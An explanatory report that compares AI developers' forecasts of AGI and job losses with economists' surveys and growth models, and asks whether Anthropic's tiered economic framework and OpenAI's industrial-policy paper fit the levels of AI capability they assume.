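# Do proposed post-AGI social policies match the capability assumptions behind them?

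## What AI developers forecast for capability and jobs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across the full range of cognitive work. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are all trying to build AGI, think that it or something close to it could arrive within a few years. Most households live on wages, so machines that could do most jobs would threaten their income. The companies, along with think tanks and economists, have proposed responses that include retraining, longer unemployment benefits, regular cash payments, taxes on AI and public investment funds. Each proposal rests on an assumption about how capable AI will be, which is sometimes more modest than the proposer's forecasts elsewhere. Anthropic (2026), for example, designed its policy framework for AI that exists now or will arrive within roughly a year.

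### The forecasts

Two founders of Google DeepMind have forecast when AGI will arrive, but they define it somewhat differently. Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI", a system that can do the cognitive things a typical person can do, before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65% (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, Digg, November 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, expects AGI within two to three years (*'It's Soon'*, The Free Press Journal, October 2026). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed a hard test for it, which is to train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A system could meet Legg's definition and fall far short of Hassabis's, yet still do a great deal of office work. Neither forecast includes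 an estimate of job losses.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028 it aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, which, unlike the intern, could set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). This target covers one occupation inside one company, but it matters for every other forecast because AI that helps to build better AI could bring the later dates forward. However, OpenAI expects the research steps that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks.

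The best-known unemployment figure comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In May 2025 he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. He was talking about half of junior office jobs, not half of all jobs or all office jobs as many retellings suggest, and he said "could". In the same interview he described an economy that grows 10% a year while 20% of people have no work, and called this one very possible scenario.

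Amodei has since restated the forecast several times, with changes that matter for policy. In the January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei described AI as a general substitute for human labour and made a much larger claim about capability. If the exponential progress of the past decade continues, Amodei wrote, AI will be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years at most (quoted in Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026), though this continuation "is not certain". By May, Amodei had softened the forecast's tone. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, traces how Amodei began to describe automation as multiplying what workers produce, then turned darker again in June.

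*Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, is the latest version of Amodei's forecast in his own words. It says that "powerful AI", his preferred term for something like AGI, is likely if current trends hold for only another year or two. He sees a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job losses despite everyone's efforts to prevent them, and thinks this may be "an intrinsic property of the technology". The passage on jobs gives no unemployment rate. His forecast has therefore become vaguer about the size of the losses and more pessimistic about their duration, and lasting losses call for different policies from temporary ones.

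### From capability to lost jobs

A forecast of what AI will be able to do doesn't establish how fast firms will adopt it or how many people will lose work as a result, though public debate often treats it as if it did. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, attributes the wide spread of job forecasts to several unknowns, including the speed of AI progress, the pace of adoption, how well AI substitutes for people, and how well firms and workers adapt.

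Amodei distinguishes capability from adoption. In the January essay, he expects powerful AI, technically able to do most or all jobs, in much less than five years. His job forecast has a longer window and covers only junior office work, because firms take time to change how they operate. But he thinks slow adoption will only delay the effect on jobs, because start-ups with few employees will take customers from established companies that are slow to adopt AI.

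Even full adoption need not put people out of work. The argument Amodei used in May 2026 goes back to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Suppose AI takes over 90% of a job. Workers can spend all their time on the remaining 10%, so each can produce ten times as much. The firm keeps its whole staff only if it can sell ten times as much. If sales only double, it needs one worker in five. Job losses therefore depend on how much more customers buy when the product becomes cheaper, which no benchmark of AI ability can measure.

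It also depends on whether people keep doing the last 10%. Amodei argued in January that they may not, because developers record the tasks at which their models fail and train the next model on them. This is the main reason to expect AI to differ from the threshing machine, which could not be trained to do a farmer's other tasks.

Three scenarios follow from this, and they differ in which essential tasks still need a person. A task is essential if production stops without it.

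- **Tool AI** raises people's output but still needs them for every essential task. An accountant closes the books in a day instead of a week, and nobody can close them without the accountant.
- **Partial automation** begins when AI does some essential tasks alone while others still need people. The others might be the physical ones. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, told an interviewer in 2025 that a fall in white-collar employment was almost guaranteed within two to five years, and Fortune (2025) reported the worry that progress in robotics would lag behind and make for a "pretty terrible decade".
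- **Full automation** means that AI and robots can do every essential task without people. Economists often call AI of this kind "transformative".

If AI does 95% of the essential tasks, automation is still partial, and people can still sell labor that production requires. Economic models predict very different wages under partial and full automation. AGI as most developers define it would not by itself bring about full automation, because a system could match every human cognitive ability and still be unable to do physical work.

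### Where capability and employment stand in late 2026

The evaluation group METR publishes the most cited measure of how much work AI can do alone, called the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to an AI model. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR estimates the model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has now reached up to 27 hours. It doubles about every 3.6 months.

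A doubling time of 3.6 months means roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold at METR's earlier estimate of seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an early-2026 post, had already put the newer pace at about tenfold a year and forecast that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November. If the pace held until March 2028, OpenAI's target date, the horizon would reach nearly 600 hours, or about fifteen weeks of full-time work.

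The measure has limits that matter for jobs. A model that succeeds half the time is too unreliable for work that nobody checks. METR also has to keep replacing its tasks as models improve; METR (2026) explained in a February progress report that most of the original ones took people eight hours or less. The tasks also resemble the work at which AI improves fastest. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train models by trial and error. A computer can't check a lawyer's negotiation or a nurse's shift in the same way. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that even in its own research teams, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months.

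Employment has hardly moved. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000 (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, December 2026). The rate had been 4.2% in June. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, December 2026), or roughly one worker in 800 in a labour force of about 167 million. About ten million more people would have to be out of work for unemployment to reach even the bottom of Amodei's range. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, so for now building AI may have added more jobs than companies say they have cut because of it.

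The layoff count can overstate AI's effect, because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. It can also understate the effect, because it misses companies that stop hiring juniors. The second problem matters more here because Amodei's forecast was about entry-level jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it had no strong link to whether the employer had adopted AI. American graduates' relative position was also worsening years before ChatGPT, according to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a sceptical essay of May 2026. Researchers have not yet established how much of the decline in young workers' employment in these jobs was caused by AI.

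Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, reads the data much as the sceptics do. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory found no higher unemployment among workers whose tasks Anthropic's AI model Claude often automates than among other workers, and that McCrory does not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by mid-2027. McCrory also found no occupation in the US Labor Department's catalogue in which Claude handles every task. These findings fit tool AI, perhaps with partial automation beginning in some places. They do not refute Amodei's forecast, which has more than three years to run, and McCrory accepts that AI that automates innovation itself could change the outlook.

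### What economists expect, and why it differs

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and AI policy organisations, 38 forecasters with a proven record of accuracy, and 401 members of the public for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The researchers described three levels of AI capability that the world might reach by the end of 2030 and asked respondents for economic forecasts under each.

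In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can, for example, do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents. AI counted as having a capability only if it could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% probability, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Their median forecasts for the United States were as follows.

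| Measure | Expected, 2030 | If AI progress is rapid, 2030 | Expected, 2050 | If AI progress is rapid, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Annual economic growth | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Share of national income paid for work | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

The gap between the economists' forecasts and Amodei's looks enormous, but part of it comes from the choice of statistic. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Combining the economists' median forecasts for labour-force participation and unemployment gives a rough share of adults with a job, which is about 60% today and about 56% in 2030 if AI progress is rapid. Unemployment of 10%, the low end of Amodei's range, would also leave about 56% in work if labour-force participation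 stayed at today's level. However, retirement in an ageing population explains a good part of the economists' decline and none of Amodei's. Unemployment of 20%, the high end of his range, would leave about half of adults in work. The economists do not expect the share to fall that low even by 2050.

Disagreement about how capable AI will become explains little of the remaining differences between forecasts. AI professionals gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 62%, and economists gave them 61%. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree about the future of AI but largely agree about the economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in economists' forecasts of growth in 2030. About 5% came from differences between the scenarios. The other 95% would remain even if everyone knew which level of AI was coming, and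 most of that was each economist's own uncertainty. Economists are unsure how very capable AI would affect the economy, so their modest median forecast comes with a wide range.

The economists' main reason for expecting modest effects is slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to show up in productivity, and power plants and data centres take years to build. Even with rapid AI progress, the economists expect generative AI to assist only about 24% of American working hours in 2030. Slow adoption is a good argument for modest effects in 2030 but a weaker one for 2050, when they expect AI to assist 62% of hours and still put unemployment at 6%. Their 2050 forecast must also rest on something else, and their sector forecasts suggest that they expect people to move to work that machines do not take over. In the rapid scenario, care and service jobs grow to 57%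 of the workforce. The AI professionals are less confident of that shift. They put care and service at 50% and unemployment at 8%, which is still below Amodei's 10%.

The survey also has two weaknesses as a test of the developers' forecasts. Its capability scale may already be out of date. METR's 27-hour horizon is well past the one-day software jobs of the slow scenario, about four years early, although METR's tasks are tidier than real freelance work and don't cover robots. The larger weakness is that the survey didn't ask about full automation. In its rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at "most" tasks, so an economist can reasonably assume that the rest will keep people employed. Amodei's conditional forecast, AI that is better than people at essentially everything, removes the basis for that assumption. The 6% figure is therefore evidence about advanced partial automation, and it doesn't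 show what would happen if the developers' strongest forecast came true.

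## How wages and profits change as AI does more of the work

The labour share is the part of national income that people earn by working. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of buildings, machines, land and companies. In rich countries the capital share has historically been between 20% and 40%, according to Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). Governments could therefore pay for much of what they do by taxing wages. Karger and colleagues' survey did not cover full automation, but several economic models do. The models' results range from wages that rise forever to wages that collapse within three years, and most of the difference comes from a few assumptions.

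### A model of production

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, use one small model for all three scenarios. Production in it needs physical capital, which acts on the world, and cognitive work, which directs the action. A delivery needs a van and somebody, or something, to decide where the van goes. The cognitive work can come from people or from AI. In formulas:

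Y = (α K^θ + (1 − α) S^θ)^(1/θ)

S = (β H^ω + (1 − β) AI^ω)^(1/ω)

- Y is the economy's output, K is physical capital, which includes chips and robots, and S is the total amount of cognitive work.
- H is the cognitive work that people do, and AI is the cognitive work that AI software does.
- α (alpha) and β (beta) are weights between 0 and 1. They set how much physical capital counts relative to cognitive work, and people relative to AI.
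- θ (theta) and ω (omega) set how well one input can stand in for another. Below zero, production needs both inputs, and piling up one of them brings less and less. Between zero and 1, either input can do the job without the other, and at exactly 1 they are perfect substitutes.

Growiec and colleagues keep θ below zero in every scenario because software cannot do physical tasks such as carrying a parcel. They vary only ω, which is below zero with tool AI and above zero under full automation. Under partial automation, ω is below zero for the fraction κ (kappa) of essential tasks that still need people, and above zero for the rest, which AI can do alone.

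If each input earns roughly what it contributes, its share of income is its own term in the formula divided by the sum of the two terms. As AI grows much faster than human work, the shares approach these limits:

| Scenario | Physical capital | People | AI software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | A stable share below 100% | All the rest | 0 |
| Partial automation | The same stable share | All the rest | 0, after a larger and longer rise |
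| Full automation | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Surprisingly, the middle row shows that AI can take over most tasks while people still end up with the share of income they would have had if it had remained a tool. This happens because workers move to the tasks AI cannot do. The automated tasks become so cheap that buyers spend little on them, however many they buy, and most of the money goes to whatever is still scarce. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it is why a haircut costs more than it used to although barbers are hardly any faster. The scarcest input that production cannot do without is the bottleneck, and it earns a growing share of income. People are the bottleneck until AI can do every essential task. After that, the bottleneck is physical capital, especially chips and robots.

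The last row gives physical capital 100% of income, which holds only if cognitive work keeps growing faster than the stock of machines. But Growiec and colleagues also expect the two to grow at the same rate in the long run, and in that case their formula leaves the owners of AI software with a lasting share. This matters for a tax on AI software but not for workers, whose share goes to zero either way. The model also treats all human work as cognitive. The paper acknowledges that a shortage of robots could favour manual workers for a while, but the formulas don't include this.

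### A worked example

Suppose people and AI carry equal weight (β is one half) and people supply one unit of cognitive work. People's share of the income from cognitive work is then

1 / (1 + AI^ω)

With one unit of AI, people's share is 50% whatever the value of ω, because 1 to any power is 1. If AI grows to 100 units and complements people (ω = −1), AI^ω is 1/100 and people's share rises to 1/1.01, or about 99%. If AI grows to 100 units and replaces people (ω = 0.5), AI^ω is 10, the square root of 100, and people's share falls to 1/11, or about 9%.

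When AI complements people, a hundredfold increase in AI roughly doubles the total amount of cognitive work, and even unlimited AI could not more than double it, because the one unit of human work limits the total. When AI replaces people, the same increase raises the total about thirtyfold. A nine per cent share of a much larger total can be worth more than a half share of a small one, so the share alone does not determine pay, which also depends on how many machines there are to direct. The next table completes the example with α set to one half, θ set to −1 and one unit of physical capital at the start.

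| AI grows from 1 to 100 units | People's pay if the stock of machines stays fixed | People's pay if machines grow as fast as cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| AI complements people (ω = −1) | Up 77% | 3.9 times as high |
| AI replaces people (ω = 0.5) | Down 98% | 5.5 times as high |

In the bottom left cell, thirty times as much cognitive work is available to direct the same machines, so its price collapses. In the bottom right cell the price holds, and people earn more than five times as much as they did at the start, although their share of all income falls from 25% to under 5%. The gain is this large because ω is well below 1. If AI were a perfect substitute for people and the stock of machines grew in proportion, pay would stay the same while output grew fiftyfold.

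### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, built a model around the question of how fast the stock of machines would grow. They divide human work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs for each. Adding up a column of numbers takes almost no computation, while walking over rough ground takes a great deal, even though people find it easy. The frontier between the tasks machines can do and those only people can do advances as computing improves.

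In this model, if the amount of capital stays the same, automation first raises wages and then lowers them. Early on, machines take over some tasks and people concentrate on the others, where their work becomes more valuable. Later, too many people compete for too few tasks. In one illustration, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour. Wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, begin to fall at about 83%, and have fallen by about 85% when machines can do 91%. Only people can do the remaining 9% of tasks, but so many are available that their work is no longer scarce, and some go back to competing with machines. Partial automation therefore doesn't guarantee good wages, even though people remain necessary.

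Investment in machines pushes wages up, because it raises the output of the people who work with them and makes labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race between automation and investment. Two of them take their dates for AGI from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who estimated in May 2023 that it was 5 to 20 years away.

| Simulation | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
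|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | They grow with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | They rise a little, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail that resists | They collapse early, then start to recover around year 9 |

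With the paper's starting values, wages collapse to a little over a third of their initial level. Under full automation, they stay there while output grows 18% a year.

The result depends on whether the list of human tasks has an end. Korinek and Suh's argument for an end is that a human brain can perform only a finite amount of computation, so machines will at some point match all of it. But a society could choose to keep judges and priests human, and in the model enough of these "nostalgic jobs" keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Shortages of land or minerals have the opposite effect. When 10% of income goes to inputs in fixed supply, investment eventually stalls, and wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual.

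### Weak links

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, thinks the hard tasks will last much longer. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model production as a chain of essential tasks, which they call weak links, so total output can never exceed the output of the scarcest one. This applies the assumption of a negative ω to every task in the economy.

Economists estimated what would have happened if American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used. The private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth through 2023. Improving machines for tasks that are already automated seems to add little while the remaining tasks still depend on people, who improve slowly. The estimate is preliminary, and it relies on ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms automated in each year, a measurement the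 economists themselves call "heroic".

Their forecasts are correspondingly slow. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. Jones adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links have gone. He still accepts that AI's capabilities will keep growing very rapidly, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out.

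Weak links keep labour scarce only while people do them, and Jones's critics focus on this condition. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario in Jones's paper, but predicts at least 30% because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones allows. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between the two camps to how seriously economists take these constraints. Peter McCrory's finding that Claude handles every task in no occupation is consistent with weak links, but the rapid growth of METR's time horizon suggests that software tasks, at least, may not stay weak links for long.

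Korinek and Jones have since built a model together for Anthropic, with McCrory among their co-authors. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) follows the United States to 2030 as AI automates a growing share of cognitive work and displaced workers look for jobs in other occupations. In the modest scenario, AI does 4% of the economy's tasks by 2030 and unemployment hardly moves, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). In the substantial scenario, AI does 12% of tasks and unemployment is 4.6%. In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly a third of tasks, GDP is 32% larger than it would have been without AI, and unemployment is nearly 12%.

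The extreme scenario is the most useful of the three for judging policy. The economy is a third larger, but total pay barely changes. The labour share falls from 60% to about 45% and capital income is 81% higher, so owners of capital receive nearly all of the gain. People still do two thirds of the work in this scenario. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030* notes that it also leaves out highly capable robots and any government response. The figures are not forecasts, but they put unemployment within Amodei's 10–20% range without anything close to full automation.

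National totals also hide large differences between workers. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, split workers into three groups by their role in production. Pay falls in absolute terms for people whose work AI can replace, such as customer service agents and routine coders, because they compete with AI that keeps getting cheaper. Pay rises in line with GDP for managers, nurses and teachers, who use AI but do not compete with it. It rises faster than GDP for the engineers and researchers who build AI, because every other industry must outbid the AI companies to hire them. Their gains depend on AI continuing to need human builders, which OpenAI's automated researcher is meant to change.

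### Pay when AI can do everything

People may still work after full automation. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can do all valuable work, including physical work, given enough compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Restrepo, a Yale economist and member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it.

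AI eventually takes over all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could not keep up with the rest of the economy. People may keep some of the supplementary work, since compute has better uses elsewhere. For both kinds of work, the cost of compute limits people's pay. If five dollars' worth of compute could do an hour of someone's job, no employer would pay that person more than five dollars an hour. Wages therefore stay above zero but stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of income falls toward zero as compute multiplies.

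That endpoint is some way off by Restrepo's own figures. He estimates that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21 operations a second, and a single human brain 10^16 to 10^18. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of today's computers. Compute would need to double about sixteen times to match them, and until then it could be too scarce to replace everyone, even if AI could do any job.

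Restrepo's most hopeful result is that workers as a group never earn less than they did before AGI. In the proof, some workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they would earn more there than in the AI economy, that economy would not be using its resources efficiently, but the model assumes that it is.

This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's collapse because the two results use different starting points. Restrepo starts from an economy with no compute, in which people do everything. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, wages after the collapse equal the wage in an economy without automation, so workers lose everything that a century or more of machinery has added to their pay. Restrepo's guarantee covers total wages, not each person's wage, and it holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Workers in an AI-free zone would also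 need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo concedes this but replies that AI would help expand the supply of both. Restrepo's other reply is that people own land as well as their labour, but many people own no land.

The path to this endpoint depends on whether compute or algorithms limit automation. If AI can already do a task but compute is scarce, firms automate gradually, total wages rise throughout, and workers have time to move to other work. If compute is plentiful and algorithms advance in sudden jumps, a group of workers can lose their pay premium all at once, while workers whose tasks AI cannot yet do temporarily earn very high wages.

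### Who owns the machines

A labour share near zero would matter less if everyone owned a similar amount of capital. The economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel assume full automation and ask who would receive the income. They start from Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, when machines needed people to operate them. Each additional machine was worth less than the one before and made workers more valuable, so accumulating capital lowered its return and raised wages. If robots can build and operate other robots, capital can accumulate without its return falling much, and its share of income rises towards 100%.

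Income inequality would then come to resemble inequality of ownership. Inequality is usually measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and the poorer half hold about half of their wealth in housing, which is of little use in automated production. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich continue to save more and earn higher returns, the coefficient would keep rising. Trammell and Patel see a steep, internationally coordinated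 tax on capital as almost the only remedy.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that the capital share could rise a lot, perhaps to 70%, but argues that the labour share would fall to zero only in a special case, where machines are perfect substitutes for people or capital grows forever. Capital grows forever only if its return always exceeds the return savers demand plus the rate at which machines lose value. Fast progress raises that rate because new chips make older ones obsolete.

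The objection is sound, but it would take very fast depreciation to stop growth. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, a unit of capital produces half its own value in a year, 10% of it wears out, and savers require a return of 4%. With these numbers, growth would stop only if machines lost 46% of their value each year. Buildings and most equipment wear out far more slowly than that, though such a rate is perhaps possible for AI chips during very rapid progress. The 46% threshold also depends heavily on the assumption that capital is so productive, for which there is no direct evidence yet.

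Perfect substitution is an extreme assumption about today's economy, but it is very close to what the developers' strongest forecast describes. If AI were better than people at essentially everything, and robots were as capable, people would be only a more expensive alternative to machines in nearly all tasks. Albrecht's middle case still differs from that endpoint, and he thinks that in that case taxes on capital would hurt workers. But for most of the policies that follow, it makes little difference whether labour's share falls to 30% or to zero, since either would wreck a system that depends mainly on wages.

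### Five questions for each policy

Judging by these models, a policy can fail in five ways as automation advances. The following sections assess every proposal for all five.

1. Is there still paid work for the policy to lead to? Retraining assumes that there is. With tool AI that is a reasonable assumption. Under partial automation, it depends on how many people crowd into the remaining tasks. Under full automation, a trained worker may still find a job, but at a wage no higher than the cost of the compute that could do it.

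2. Does its money come from a source that grows in the scenario? A tax on wages brings in less and less as the labour share falls. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, total wages stagnate while capital income grows by four fifths. It also matters which owners pay, because chips and robots may go on earning when AI software has become too cheap to tax.

3. Does it arrive in time? In Korinek and Suh's bout of automation, wages collapse within a few years and do not begin to recover until about year 9. A fund that needs twenty years of growth before it can pay out would miss the whole episode. Temporary help that ends after six months would miss most of it.

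4. Does it reach those who lose income? Jackson and Kanik's three groups show that a country can grow richer on average while its call centre staff grow poorer. A payment to all citizens reaches them, while a tax cut on shares does not reach people who own none. People in other countries lose income too, and national policies rarely cover them.

5. Can the payer be held to it? Companies can go back on voluntary promises, and owners of capital can move new investment to countries with lower taxes. Growiec and colleagues add that owners would have reason to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their profits. A policy that works on paper under full automation may therefore still depend on people who no longer need workers being willing, or forced, to go on paying them.

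## Which level of AI each policy paper is written for

A policy that makes sense for tool AI can be useless under full automation, so it matters which one a paper assumes. Few papers state this directly. Most sort their advice by how many people lose their jobs, or call the future uncertain, so the reader has to infer the assumed level of AI capability from the proposed policies.

### Anthropic's three tiers

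Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework of June 2026, addressed to the US government, sorts policies into three tiers triggered mainly by the unemployment rate. The first tier is for unemployment of about 5%, a normal-looking rate that hides a lot of movement between jobs. It includes investment accounts for all Americans, training grants and wage insurance, which temporarily tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. The second tier, at about 10%, adds longer unemployment benefits and monthly payments to people who have used up those benefits. The third begins when unemployment exceeds its historical peaks.

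Because the tiers are based on unemployment, a government can use the framework without deciding how capable AI will become. But the advice within the tiers does rest on a view of future capability, since it allows for about one year of AI progress beyond June 2026. Half of that period has already passed. Amodei's forecast of powerful AI from the same month has a similar horizon, so the period the advice covers could end just as powerful AI arrives. In the summary that accompanies Amodei's essay, Anthropic concedes that AI may make some of the proposals inadequate before anyone can implement them.

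Anthropic says more about the third tier than its critics sometimes suggest. It proposes extending unemployment benefits automatically, widening relief to people who never qualified for them, and letting payments converge on a common minimum, since it is hard to justify paying people in proportion to their old wages for years. It also wants more public money for work such as care and teaching. It is reluctant to say where the money would come from and who would receive it in the long run. It lists options, including a basic income, sovereign wealth funds, and taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use, but writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies".

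The boundaries between the tiers are also unclear, because Anthropic does not specify whether it means the US unemployment peak of about 15% in April 2020 or about 25% in 1933. The top of Amodei's 10–20% range falls in the third tier if it means the 2020 peak, but his whole forecast falls short of that tier if it means the 1933 peak.

In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modelled for Anthropic, unemployment ends up close to the level of the second tier, where the remedy is temporary income support and retraining. But owners of capital receive nearly all of the economic gain in that scenario. Anthropic discusses this shift from wages to profits, and the resulting loss of tax revenue, only in the third tier. It advises governments to watch labour's share of income alongside unemployment, but sets no threshold for acting on a fall in that share.

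A government also can't tell from an unemployment rate whether it faces a temporary shock or a lasting fall in the demand for workers. Anthropic treats these as different problems and warns that some measures that help in a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting one by tying income more closely to having a job. It expects some tools from the first two tiers to be phased out if conditions move toward the third. A government with 10% unemployment would have to decide which problem it had, probably before the data were clear.

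Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), published eight months earlier, was more tentative. It collected nine ideas, most of them from outside researchers, and Anthropic did not endorse them as a set. It grouped the ideas into those for nearly all scenarios, for moderate disruption and for fast-moving change, but gave no unemployment figures for these scenarios.

Every group of policies in the 2025 paper included a tax measure: closing corporate loopholes in nearly all scenarios, taxes on computing or AI output in moderate ones, and a value-added tax or a tax on business wealth in the fastest. The 2026 framework leaves all new taxes to the third tier. Ownership measures, by contrast, moved earlier. The 2025 paper reserved public stakes in AI for the fastest scenarios, while the 2026 framework puts investment accounts, which could hold shares in AI companies, in the first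 tier because they need years to grow. Delaying a tax on AI is defensible while AI still mostly helps people work, but it leaves the framework's first two tiers without a new tax to pay for them, even though Anthropic warns that the United States may enter a crisis with large deficits.

### OpenAI's superintelligence and its shorter week

OpenAI assumes a far more capable AI. It argues in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that "incremental policy updates won't be enough" as the world moves toward superintelligence. Superintelligence means AI that can outperform the smartest people, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), so the premise goes beyond AGI. OpenAI calls for "an even more ambitious form of industrial policy" in the full paper, as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says AI could mean a 4-day week*.

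OpenAI's paper also makes a more concrete forecast that, if progress continues, systems will be "capable of carrying out projects that currently take people months", as the BBC reported in *OpenAI encourages firms to trial four-day weeks to adapt to AI era*. If METR's time horizon kept growing at its present pace, it would reach a month of full-time work, about 170 hours, around September 2027, though only at a 50% success rate.

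The proposals that follow are hard to match with this premise. In the best known, which NDTV quotes, governments would encourage companies and unions to test a four-day, 32-hour week at full pay. Output would stay constant during the pilot, and afterwards the saved hours would become a permanent shorter week or paid leave. Staff who produce in 32 hours what used to take 40 have become 25% more productive, a gain that fits fairly modest tool AI. An employer with software that could finish a three-month project alone would have more reason to ask whether to keep the staff than how to share out the saved hours.

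Several other proposals also depend on people having jobs, or at least paid work. OpenAI wants employers to pass on savings from AI as better pensions, healthcare and childcare. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper* lists two more proposals: benefits that stay with workers when they change jobs, and a "Right to AI", under which governments would help make access to AI as common as access to electricity. Access to AI raises the income of people who can sell what they make with it, but the models of full automation suggest that these sales would bring in less and less.

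The rest of the paper is better suited to its premise. OpenAI proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth and, as The Decoder reports, higher capital gains taxes for top earners. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) also lists taxes on automated labour and safety nets that expand automatically. None of these measures requires people to have an employer. But OpenAI groups its ideas by theme, economic opportunity first and resilience second, which gives governments little help in deciding which ones would still be useful once AI could routinely carry out months-long projects.

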